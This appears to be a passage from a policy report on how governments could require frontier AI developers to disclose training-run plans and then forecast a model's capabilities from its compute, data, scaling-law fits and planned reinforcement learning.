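The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. It neither creates nor rules out a duty to disclose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to participate, and that those that participate may face more probing questions about architecture and training data. A developer preparing an unusually capable model has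 the most reason to avoid such questions. The government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover access to major new models before and after release, which again requires the model to exist.

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest of these companies must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The threshold counts compute that a company intends to use, so the law can cover a developer early in its first large run. It does not require the developer to file a training plan for that run or the next one.

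The main duties in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise concern safety frameworks and incident reports rather than plans for particular training runs. For Illinois, Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) lists only rules on AI in employment and recruitment, which concern the use of finished systems. It describes the law as of about July 2026, so an official relying on it would need to check whether Illinois has since passed a law on frontier models.

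None of the federal or state measures described here requires a developer to disclose the plan for a run that has not begun, so a regulator in the United States, like one in Britain, would need the developer's agreement. The regulator could appeal to a promise made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, where sixteen companies committed to assess risks "before and during training" as appropriate, and to share details they could not publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield argues that complying would take little extra work, because a company about to spend heavily on a run will already have worked out its size, dates and location.

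### What to ask for

A useful request covers more than the size of the training run. The table lists the main items and shows where EU law applies to them. "If contested" means the Commission expects or advises a developer to supply the item when disputing its model's classification. The last column refers to the Annex XI documentation for models on the market.

| Item | Why the forecaster needs it | EU law before the run | EU law after release |
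|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Sets the scale of the run | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Number format | Affects chip speed and what each operation achieves | No | Not named |
| Total parameters | Indicates how much the model can store | If contested | Yes |
| Active parameters | Needed to calculate the compute | Not named separately | Not named separately |
| Tokens and data mix | Show how much the model learns from, and about what | If contested | Yes |
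| Architectural changes | May make past runs a poor guide | If contested | Yes, as part of the design |
| Results of small test models | Show how fast this design improves with scale | In part, if contested | Not named |
| Post-training plan | Covers reinforcement learning and other late gains | Compute in the total; methods if contested | Yes |
| Expected computing budget in use | Affects how well the finished model performs | No | Not named |
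| AI's share of the research | Helps explain unusually fast algorithmic progress | No | No |

A forecaster needs both the total and active parameter counts because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose the model in the invented plan has 2 trillion parameters, of which 250 billion are active at a time. An official who put the total into the first formula would get 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training, eight times the right answer.

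The number format is the length of the numbers that the chips multiply, such as 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving the length often lets a chip process them about twice as fast. The EU guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. This keeps the filing simple, but an official who checked an 8-bit run against a chip's 16-bit speed could underestimate the cluster's power by half.

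The government should ask what the training data will contain as well as how much there will be. Belfield gives the example of biological sequences, such as DNA, which would make dangerous biological abilities more likely. For text models, knowing the shares of computer code, scientific papers and synthetic data would similarly help forecast abilities. The developer should also state how many times it will repeat the same data, because a model usually learns more from a trillion new tokens than from another pass over a trillion old ones.

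The results of small test models are probably the hardest item for a regulator to obtain from anyone but the developer. Before a large run, a developer can train a series of much smaller models with the same design and see how quickly they improve. The regulator should ask for every model in the series, with its compute, data and scores, including the ones that went badly. If it receives only a fitted curve, it can't tell whether the developer dropped results that would have pointed to a stronger model.

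The post-training plan should state the compute for each stage, the kinds of task the model will train on and how the training process will score its attempts. In the invented plan, a filing that covered only pre-training would report 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law and the old Commerce proposal, although the whole run is above it.

The regulator should also ask how much computation the developer expects the finished model to use on a task, since AISI has found that this changes a model's measured ability. The developer should state the amount it will allow in its own tests and the largest amount it plans to offer customers or its researchers.

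AI's share of the research is the least settled item, because developers have no common way to measure it. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had proposed a framework for disclosing it. Until a standard exists, a regulator could ask which parts of the work AI systems do without step-by-step direction, how much compute their experiments use, and which changes in the new design came from those systems. The answers would be less precise than a token count, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that an outsider without them may not notice that progress has sped up.

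### What an outsider can find without a filing

A regulator without these powers might try to base its forecast on public information. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited how much of that information exists. Costa collected public records up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed (available only through the developer's own service) and 35 open-weight (anyone can download their parameters). He took the compute figures mainly from the research group Epoch AI and Our World in Data, and added developers' release reports where he could.

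He found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had one. METR had measured the time horizon of 26 systems, all closed. Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Only seven systems in the sample had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, which leaves an outsider few data points for predicting one from the other.

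Costa warns against treating the gaps as random. Whether the public knows a model's compute depends on its developer, its release date and whether people can download it. A forecaster who fits a curve to the systems with known compute assumes that the undisclosed ones follow the same curve. There is little reason to expect this, since a developer may keep a figure private because its methods have changed.

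The audit is a preprint by a single author, who chose systems partly for their use in the analysis he first planned. He calls the collection a sample, not a census, and lists four known systems that it lacks. Compute figures are missing for about 70 per cent of the closed systems in his sample, and this share may not hold for the whole industry. The developers of the other eight closed systems didn't necessarily disclose the figures, since outside researchers can estimate a model's compute without the developer's help.

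Costa looked only at public evidence and notes that developers may hold much fuller records. A regulator should ask for the compute, design and test results of the developer's past models along with the new plan, because a plan is hard to interpret without earlier runs to compare it with. Under the Act, the Commission can already request much of this information for models on the EU market.

### Checking that the filing is true

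A developer could understate its plan, or change it after filing. Compute is the easiest item to check, because a large run needs many chips for a long time. The regulator can calculate the total from the model's design and again from the hardware, and ask the developer to explain any large difference. Belfield also proposes that developers disclose where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how much computing power it has and where its electricity comes from.

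If the developer rents its chips, the government can check the filing against the cloud company's invoices and usage records. Suppose these show that the developer in the invented plan reserved 80,000 chips for 109 days, rather than the 40,000 it filed. At the same speed and utilisation, 80,000 chips could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the filed total. The filing could still be accurate, because the extra chips might be serving customers or running experiments, but the government would have good reason to ask for logs showing what each group of chips was doing.

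A developer that owns its data centres has no such invoices, so the regulator would have to rely on the chip maker's sales records, electricity use and the developer's own logs. Belfield notes that satellite images can reveal gas turbines on a site or a connection to a nearby power plant. He argues that a cluster drawing a gigawatt would be economical only for a frontier training run, which would make the largest runs hard to hide. But developers can now also use large amounts of computation for reinforcement learning and for running models for customers, so a big cluster is weaker evidence of a particular training run than his argument implies.

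Finding an undeclared run is even harder. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines the difficulties of verifying both declared and undeclared runs. The old Commerce proposal would have helped by requiring owners to report large clusters as well as runs, but its cluster threshold was high. The 40,000 hypothetical chips have a combined peak speed of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, less than half the cluster threshold. They could still complete a run well above the reporting threshold for runs in less than four months. A regulator relying on a register of clusters would need to base its threshold on how much computation a cluster can do over several months.

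Hardware records show almost nothing about the data mix, the architecture or the results of small test models. To check those, the regulator needs to see the developer's internal documents and code, or speak to the staff who wrote the plan. Employees may also report a false filing if the law protects them from retaliation. An easier precaution is to ask for the documents that the company's managers used to approve the run, because keeping one plan for managers and another for the government is awkward.

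An accurate filing can also go out of date, because developers may extend a run that is going well, replace part of the data or add a new stage of reinforcement learning. EU law requires some updates. A developer whose first estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if it will pass the threshold. If the Commission has accepted a developer's case against classification, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. Developers must also keep their Annex XI documentation current.

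The duty to amend should cover any change that could affect the forecast. A regulator might require an amendment within a week if planned compute rises by more than 10 per cent, or if the developer changes the architecture, the data mix or the post-training method. The EU's 30 per cent margin would be too loose for this purpose, because it would let the hypothetical run grow from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP without requiring a new estimate.

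Penalties have to be large compared with what a developer gains by leaving something out. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the invented plan, an omission that lowered the forecast could save the developer $30 million in safeguards, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if discovery were certain. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers to an Article 91 request. For a company with an invented turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, so an omission that saved $30 million would lose money on average if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum were above 5 per cent. If the omission avoided the six-month delay, which also costs $600 million in the invented plan, even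 the EU's maximum would deter the developer only if it was almost certain to be caught.

A developer faces no penalty for withholding information that the regulator never requested. The filing form should therefore require an answer for every item in the table, even if the answer is "none" or "not yet decided", and a named executive should sign it. A developer that had run small test models and wrote "none" would then be making a false statement, which is much easier to punish than silence.

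## Forecasting test scores from compute and data

With a complete training plan, the regulator can calculate a forecast of the model's test score. It works out how much larger the new run is than an earlier one, estimates how much better the new model will predict text, and converts that improvement into a benchmark score. Calculating the size of the run is simple arithmetic, but converting the improvement into a score requires several assumptions, and a wrong one can shift the forecast by 15 points or more.

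In the invented plan from the previous section, the developer will pre-train a model with 250 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens. The model's predecessor, also invented, had 150 billion active parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, pre-training took 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the predecessor and will take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the new model, about 6.7 times as much. Neither figure includes post-training, which needs a separate estimate.

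The formula counts only active parameters, and the exact way of counting them matters little. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether to count the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of counting and got a reasonable scaling law from each.

### From size and data to prediction error

Researchers measure how badly a language model predicts text by its loss. For each token of a test text, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. The most widely used formula for it, according to Lourie and colleagues, is one that Hoffmann and colleagues popularized in 2022, often known as the Chinchilla law:

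loss = *E* + *A* / *P*ᵃ + *B* / *D*ᵇ

As before, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from limited parameters, and the third is the extra error from limited data. *A* and *B* set the size of these errors, while the exponents *a* and *b* determine how fast they shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Researchers find all five constants by training a series of small models and fitting the formula to their losses.

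For the example, take the invented constants *E* = 1.8, *A* = 480, *a* = 0.35, *B* = 2,100 and *b* = 0.37. The losses are then:

- **Predecessor:** 1.8 + 0.059 + 0.028 = 1.887
- **New model:** 1.8 + 0.049 + 0.017 = 1.866

The loss falls by only about 1 per cent, although the run is 6.7 times larger, because most of the loss is *E*, which training cannot reduce. The part that training can reduce falls by about a quarter. An official who saw only the two total losses could easily conclude that the new model would be barely better than the old one, which is one reason to predict a test score as well.

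The regulator needs the parameter and token counts, not just the compute figure, because a given amount of compute can produce models with different losses. The developer could spend the same 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model with 1 trillion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the same constants, its loss would be 1.858, and its improvement over the predecessor would be more than a third larger. The developer might still prefer the smaller model because it costs less to run for customers.

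The formula's constants depend on how a developer builds its models. Two models of the same size will have different losses if they are trained on different data or divide text into tokens differently, so a regulator can't safely use one company's constants to forecast another's models. The formula also assumes that the model trains on each piece of data only once, and it will predict too low a loss if the developer plans to repeat the data many times.

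### From prediction error to a test score

Suppose that the predecessor scored 30 per cent on an invented benchmark of 100 hacking tasks, none of which can be solved by guessing. The regulator wants to know how many the new model will solve. A score can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent, so forecasters often assume that it follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while models fail nearly every task, faster in the middle, and slowly again near the top.

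The forecaster can draw this curve against the loss or directly against compute. Drawing it against compute is simpler, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds. A score of 30 per cent means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. On the usual S-shaped curve, the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) rises by a fixed amount each time compute grows tenfold. If *S*₀ and *C*₀ are the predecessor's score and compute, *S* and *C* those of the new model, and *k* the rise in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, then

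ln(*S* / (1 − *S*)) = ln(*S*₀ / (1 − *S*₀)) + *k* × log₁₀(*C* / *C*₀).

With a slope *k* of 1.5, the right-hand side is −0.85 + 1.5 × 0.82, or 0.39, which converts back to a score of about 60 per cent. For the same training plan, a slope of 0.8 would give 45 per cent and a slope of 2.5 would give 77 per cent.

The forecaster has to estimate the slope from other models. Suppose an older model from the same developer used a tenth of the predecessor's compute and solved 9 of the 100 tasks. Its log-odds were −2.31 and the predecessor's were −0.85, so the slope is about 1.5. But a model that solved 9 of these tasks could easily have solved 6 or 12 of another 100 equally hard tasks. A score of 6 would raise the slope to 1.9 and the forecast to 67 per cent, while 12 would lower them to 1.1 and 52 per cent. A slope fitted to two models on a small benchmark is therefore a rough guide, and the forecaster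 should use as many models and tasks as possible.

Even good measurements leave the choice of curve open. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that another formula fitted their results well:

−ln *S* = *A* / *C*ᵃ,

where *A* and *a* are new constants that the forecaster fits separately for each benchmark. This curve can also have an S shape, but it approaches 100 per cent more slowly. If it passes through the same two invented scores, 9 and 30 per cent, it gives a forecast of 51 per cent instead of about 60. Two points can't show which curve is right. The forecaster would need scores from models spread over a wide range of compute, preferably including some that already do well on the benchmark.

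On a multiple-choice benchmark, the forecaster must first remove the part of the score that comes from guessing. Krajewski and colleagues subtract the score expected from random guessing, then divide by the difference between that score and a perfect one. With four options per question, a score of 30 per cent becomes (30 − 25) / (100 − 25), or just under 7 per cent. A model at that level is only slightly better than guessing, so its score is a poor starting point for a forecast.

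### Allowing for better algorithms

The forecast of 60 per cent assumes the developer will train the new model with the same methods as its predecessor. If better algorithms triple the new run's effective compute, to 20 times the predecessor's, the forecast rises to 75 per cent at a slope of 1.5.

The developer can estimate this gain by training small models with the old and new methods on the same data and measuring how much extra compute the old method needs to reach the same loss. The result may not hold for a much larger model, because some changes become more or less useful with size. Lourie and colleagues tested different positions for normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Placing these layers before the main computations worked better as models grew. An official who receives one figure for the algorithmic gain should therefore ask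 for its value at several model sizes and check whether it rises with size.

It is also easy to count the same gain twice. Suppose the developer's methods had already improved threefold between the older model, which solved 9 tasks, and the predecessor. Effective compute would then have grown 30-fold between them, not tenfold, and the slope per tenfold increase in effective compute would be only about 1. With another threefold gain, the forecast for the new model is about 61 per cent. The forecast of 75 per cent would be too high, because its slope already includes the benefit of earlier improvements. The developer can avoid this mistake by training a series of test models with one fixed method.

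The table gives the forecast when one assumption in the invented plan changes and the others stay the same.

| Starting assumption | Alternative | New forecast (from 60%) | Disclosure that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30% lower or higher | 54% or 64% | Active parameters and tokens, checked against hardware records |
| Predecessor's score of 30% | 25% or 35% | 53% or 65% | None, if the regulator can test the predecessor itself |
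| Slope of 1.5 | 0.8 or 2.5 | 45% or 77% | Scores of all small test models and past models on the same benchmark |
| No algorithmic gain | Threefold gain | 75% | Small runs comparing the old and new methods |
| Usual S-shaped curve | The formula of Krajewski and colleagues | 51% | Scores from models over a wide range of compute |

The slope contributes the most uncertainty in this example, and compute contributes relatively little. With a slope of 2.5 and a threefold algorithmic gain, the forecast would be 92 per cent, so even with an accurate compute figure, the regulator could be unable to say whether the model will solve fewer than half the tasks or nearly all of them.

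### How accurate forecasts of loss have been

For years, developers have forecast a model's loss from smaller training runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as an example of a developer trying to predict key training statistics this way so that it could budget and plan. But a company's report of a successful forecast after the event is weak evidence, because outsiders can't tell how many other forecasts failed.

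A forecast is more convincing when researchers publish it before the run. Marin, an open research project, did this for the largest model in its Delphi series. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes a smaller model in the series, reports that the forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss. The large run used 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, 300 times more compute than the forecast needed. Marin trained the whole series with one recipe, which probably made prediction easier than it would be for a developer that keeps changing its methods.

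The team tried again with a model of a different design, which has 129 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion at a time. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that Marin announced an expected loss of 2.252 before training began. The finished run had a lower loss, so the forecast underestimated the model. For a regulator worried about dangerous abilities, an underestimate is more worrying than an overestimate.

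An error of 0.2 per cent matters when the whole improvement is about 1 per cent. In the invented plan, 0.2 per cent of the new model's loss is about 0.004, nearly a fifth of the expected fall. If the log-odds of solving a task rise steadily as the loss falls, an error of that size would move the forecast score by about 5 points in either direction. Marin's result is about as accurate as can be expected, so a score forecast based on predicted loss will probably have at least this much uncertainty, even before adding uncertainty about the slope.

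Poorly tuned small models can also lead to misleading forecasts. Before a training run, researchers must choose settings such as how much the model's parameters change after each batch of examples. Lourie and colleagues fitted their scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest in the fit. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 16 it had not fully appeared, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

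This is encouraging, because many researchers had concluded that such small models were useless for forecasting. A regulator should therefore also ask how many settings a developer tried at each size when it reports small-model results, since an irregular curve may only reflect poor tuning. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with thorough tuning, small errors grow as a forecaster extends the curve. They trust small experiments more for showing which of two designs will be better at scale than for predicting the exact loss.

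### How accurate forecasts of scores have been

The best-known forecasts of test scores also come from developers. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by fitting a curve to smaller models trained with about a thousandth of the compute. The average pass rate followed the curve, but on some individual problems larger models did worse than smaller ones. For Llama 3, Meta used training compute to predict the probability the model would give to the correct answers in multiple-choice tests, then converted this into a score with an S-shaped curve. Both companies relied on measurements of their own small models, so a regulator without those results could not have repeated either forecast.

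These successes may not be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found no regular curve for most tasks in results from two earlier projects. Some scores fell as models grew, some showed no trend, and some stayed flat before jumping. Lourie and colleagues, citing Lourie's earlier work, report that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. A change in the training data, or in the text that researchers use to measure loss, could also change the curve, so a regular pattern in one developer's models may not hold for another's. The 2025 paper describes its result as one about current practice, which better methods might improve.

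Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained their own models under controlled conditions and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They did 130 training runs, using models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of data. They fitted their formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was about 2 percentage points. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

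In these experiments, methods that predicted the loss first and then converted it into a score had average errors of 4 to 5 points, compared with about 1.5 points for the direct formula. The two-step methods often fitted the existing models better, but errors in the predicted loss grew in the conversion to a score. This suggests that a regulator should plot the score curve directly against compute and calculate the loss as a check on the plan.

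The step from the predecessor to the new model in the invented plan also happens to be a 6.7-fold increase. But the largest Apple models used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and the planned run is more than 2,000 times larger. The Apple team's main fits used 20 tokens per parameter and its other runs used up to 160, whereas the invented plan uses 240. The team did not test models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and it measured its models before any post-training. It also held the data mix fixed. When it trained similar models on general web text alone, scores on code and maths fell to about the level of chance, so a forecast that ignored a change in the data could be badly wrong.

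The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they say their forecasts become reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. In the other paper, models may never have reached that threshold on many of the irregular tasks, although this would not explain scores that fell with size. An official can apply the same test to a developer's results. If the small models still score near zero on a hacking benchmark, an ordinary curve fitted to those scores would not be a reliable basis for a forecast.

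This is a serious problem for safety forecasts, because small models usually fail the hard tasks that would show a dangerous ability. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) propose getting around it by giving each model varying amounts of help, either by showing it part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence its answer. Small models then start to solve some of the problems. The researchers fit one curve to all the results, with compute and the amount of help as inputs, and use it to predict what a large model would score with no help.

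The method was tested on Marin's Delphi models. The largest, trained with 10²³ FLOP, solved 25.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems. With hints, a curve fitted to models trained with no more than 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute, predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. Without hints, the forecast from the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and harder benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the worst case that the paper describes, the curve fitted without hints predicted a score close to 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent.

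The comparison exaggerates how bad ordinary forecasts are in general, because van Adrichem and colleagues mainly reported cases in which some models scored zero. Their best result also depended on repeating the small runs from different random starting points. With a single run for most compute budgets, the average error over several forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Delphi was the only one of their five families that its developer designed as a series for studying scaling. They also have not tried hints on safety tests.

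A regulator could use this method only if it could run the small models itself or get the developer to run the hinted tests. Ordinary scores would not be enough, because most of them would be zero. The tests also need worked solutions, which would themselves be dangerous for some hacking or biology tasks.

Forecasts are less reliable when they extend from one developer's models to another's. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to versions of two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, then predicted the results of five other models on arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which used about five times as much compute as the larger model in the fit, the errors were between 0.2 and 3.1 points. For Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they reached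 almost 10 points. The worst error was on a small Gemma model, whose common-sense reasoning score the formula underestimated by 26 points, even though the model had used less compute than either Llama model in the fit.

That formula needs only compute, the length of the prompt and the maximum length the model can handle, all of which could appear in a filing. The result for the large Llama model suggests that the filing is most useful when the regulator also has scores for smaller models from the same family. Five test models are too few to show how large the errors usually are.

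Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict how scores change. They trained it on runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters and tested it on others with up to 12 billion. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve, even though they gave the curve the true future loss. The network also predicts a range for each score, and its 80 per cent ranges contained the actual score 77.6 per cent of the time.

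But the network needs the scores from the first 20 per cent of a run to predict the rest, and a regulator deciding whether a run should start would not have them. The method could help to revise a forecast during training, but its low error should not count as evidence about forecasts that a regulator makes beforehand.

### What the regulator can forecast at each level of access

The regulator can use public data alone to estimate the best score that models trained with a given amount of compute are likely to reach. Zhang and colleagues did this with about 5,000 existing evaluation results and more than 2,000 of their own, covering models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated ceiling was 54 per cent on a set of hard maths problems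 and 42 per cent on difficult science questions.

A ceiling is more useful to a regulator than an average because the regulator wants to know what a competent developer could achieve after post-training. The researchers checked the method by fitting the curve to older models and counting how many newer ones exceeded it. The share that stayed below the ceiling differed from the intended 98 per cent by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a single ceiling that ignored compute. Knowing a model's compute therefore improved the forecast modestly. These figures measure how often models passed the ceiling, not by how much, so they can't be compared with the errors in predicted scores above.

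The ceiling stayed fairly stable for four of the six benchmarks. For maths it kept rising, so newer models scored higher than the old curve allowed for the same compute. Better algorithms and post-training would produce this effect, and a regulator using an old curve would underestimate new models. Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models only within the range of compute covered by the older ones. Frontier developers usually plan runs beyond that range, where nobody has checked the method.

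The main obstacle for an outsider is that the public often doesn't know a closed model's compute, as Costa's audit found. In the invented example, suppose an official without a filing knew only that the next run would use between 3 and 20 times its predecessor's compute. With slopes from 0.8 to 2.5 and an algorithmic gain of up to threefold, the forecasts would range from 39 to 97 per cent. The official could predict little more than that the new model would be better than the old one.

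The filed plan fixes the compute ratio at 6.7 and narrows the forecast range to between 45 and 92 per cent. That range rules out the weakest outcomes and might be enough to decide which testers to hire, but it would not settle whether the model will solve more than half of the hacking tasks. If the plan also reveals changes in data or architecture that make the old slope doubtful, the forecast may have to be wider than the one the regulator would have made without knowing about them.

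With the developer's small-model results, the regulator can estimate the slope and the algorithmic gain instead of guessing them. If it puts the slope between 1.3 and 1.7 and the gain between two- and threefold, the forecast is 65 to 80 per cent, and it can say with some confidence that the model will score above 50 per cent. The low end of all these forecast ranges combines the lowest assumptions, and the high end combines the highest. The ranges are not probabilities, and turning one into a probability would require a record of how often earlier forecasts were right.

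| What the regulator has | Invented range of forecasts | Closest published evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 39–97% | Zhang and colleagues: score ceilings, checked only within the known range of compute | Compute is often unknown, and old curves miss better methods |
| Filed training plan | 45–92% | Montgomery and colleagues: errors of 0.2 to 26 points on other models | The slope may come from a different family of models |
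| Plan and small-model results | 65–80% | Krajewski and colleagues: about 2 points; van Adrichem and colleagues: a median of 4.3 points with hints | Far smaller models than the planned run, and dependence on the developer |

Developers already produce much of what a regulator with the highest level of access would need. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on one of the company's models, describes a scaling-focused framework for making pre-training decisions, so the company presumably has results from smaller runs. A regulator could request these results instead of new experiments. If the developer never ran the benchmark the regulator cares about, the regulator would have to ask it to run that benchmark on its saved small models, which takes much less compute than training new ones.

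None of these studies forecasts a run as large as the invented one, whose pre-training, at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is 900 times the size of the largest Delphi run. Forecasts that work well up to 10²³ FLOP may keep working at larger scales, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 suggests that large companies can extend them a long way. But the regulator's first few forecasts would rely on an untested extrapolation. It can reduce the risk by asking the developer for small-model results for both its last large run and the next one. The regulator could then use only the earlier run's small-model results to forecast the previous model's score, and compare the forecast with the 30 per cent it actually got. If that forecast were wrong by 20 points, a range of 65 to 80 per cent for the new model would be much too narrow.

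## From predicted scores to the chance of a dangerous capability

The 60 per cent forecast for the invented model is based on the compute and data in its pre-training. But post-training takes 6 × 10²⁵ of the run's 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 40 per cent, and the finished model's score will also depend on the tools people give it and how much computation they let it use on each task. To estimate the chance of a dangerous capability, a regulator has to allow for all of this and decide what score would count as dangerous.

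### Whether pre-training still predicts ability

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws built on pre-training scale could soon lose their predictive basis. For several years, more pre-training had reliably produced better models. Regulators could use a model's compute and data to estimate roughly how large an advance it would be, and they needed to watch only the few companies with enough chips for large pre-training runs.

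Caputo saw signs that this period was ending. Leading developers had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, and good training text was running short. One estimate put the world's stock at around 300 trillion tokens, while leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were getting better scores by using more computation after training. If most new ability comes from such methods, a threshold based on pre-training will miss some of the strongest models, and a forecast based on pre-training will be too low.

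Caputo's argument is conditional, since he accepts that a breakthrough in data could revive pre-training and that developers may find new forms of scaling that make progress predictable again. He also doubted that the EU's training-compute threshold would capture what makes reasoning models strong. The Commission's later guidelines partly address this by counting compute used for post-training and synthetic data, but they still exclude the compute a model uses once it is finished.

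A later paper, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), found that models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The relationship became more regular as reinforcement learning increased, and pre-training loss predicted scores better after extensive reinforcement learning than before any. These results suggest that a regulator can still use pre-training to judge which of two planned models will be stronger, if both will get similar reinforcement learning. To predict how strong either will be, the regulator also needs to know how much reinforcement learning the developer plans and how well the method works.

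### Predicting the gain from reinforcement learning

The main evidence that these gains are predictable comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia GB200 chips to compare training methods, and combined the best choices into one they call ScaleRL. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems whose answers software could check. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured how often the model solved them, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

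*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)ᵇ)

*R* is the score after an amount *C* of reinforcement-learning compute, and *R*₀ is the score at the start. *A* is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. *M* is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and the exponent *b* determines how steeply the curve rises.

To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and then continued the run to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 chip-hours and continued to 45,000. In both cases the later scores closely followed the curve. The fitted ceiling for the smaller model was 64.5 per cent, and its score levelled off near 65. Researchers usually fit a power law to pre-training, but a power law fitted to the same part of the smaller model's run gave a ceiling of 100 per cent.

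The study's error margin of 2 percentage points is based on how much the fitted ceiling varied when the researchers repeated the same training three times. A forecast could miss the eventual score by more than that, especially if the developer changes its method.

Khatri and colleagues found that different reinforcement learning methods have different ceilings. In one experiment, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Some methods that looked better at first fell behind with more compute. If a regulator knew how much reinforcement learning a developer planned but not the method, its forecast could be wrong by 9 percentage points or more.

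Like the neural network of Hu and colleagues, ScaleRL needs results from the early part of a run. To forecast before training, the regulator would have to use a curve from the developer's previous model and assume that the new one will respond similarly. The tests also increased compute less than threefold, whereas Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. Post-training in the invented plan would take about 42 million chip-hours, more than 400 times ScaleRL's longest run, although the study used faster chips.

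The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. A regulator cares about abilities that the developer may not have trained for directly, and these seem harder to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. One run trained a 14-billion-parameter model on maths alone, and the other added some coding problems. The forecasts were reliable for maths tests but much less so for coding and planning.

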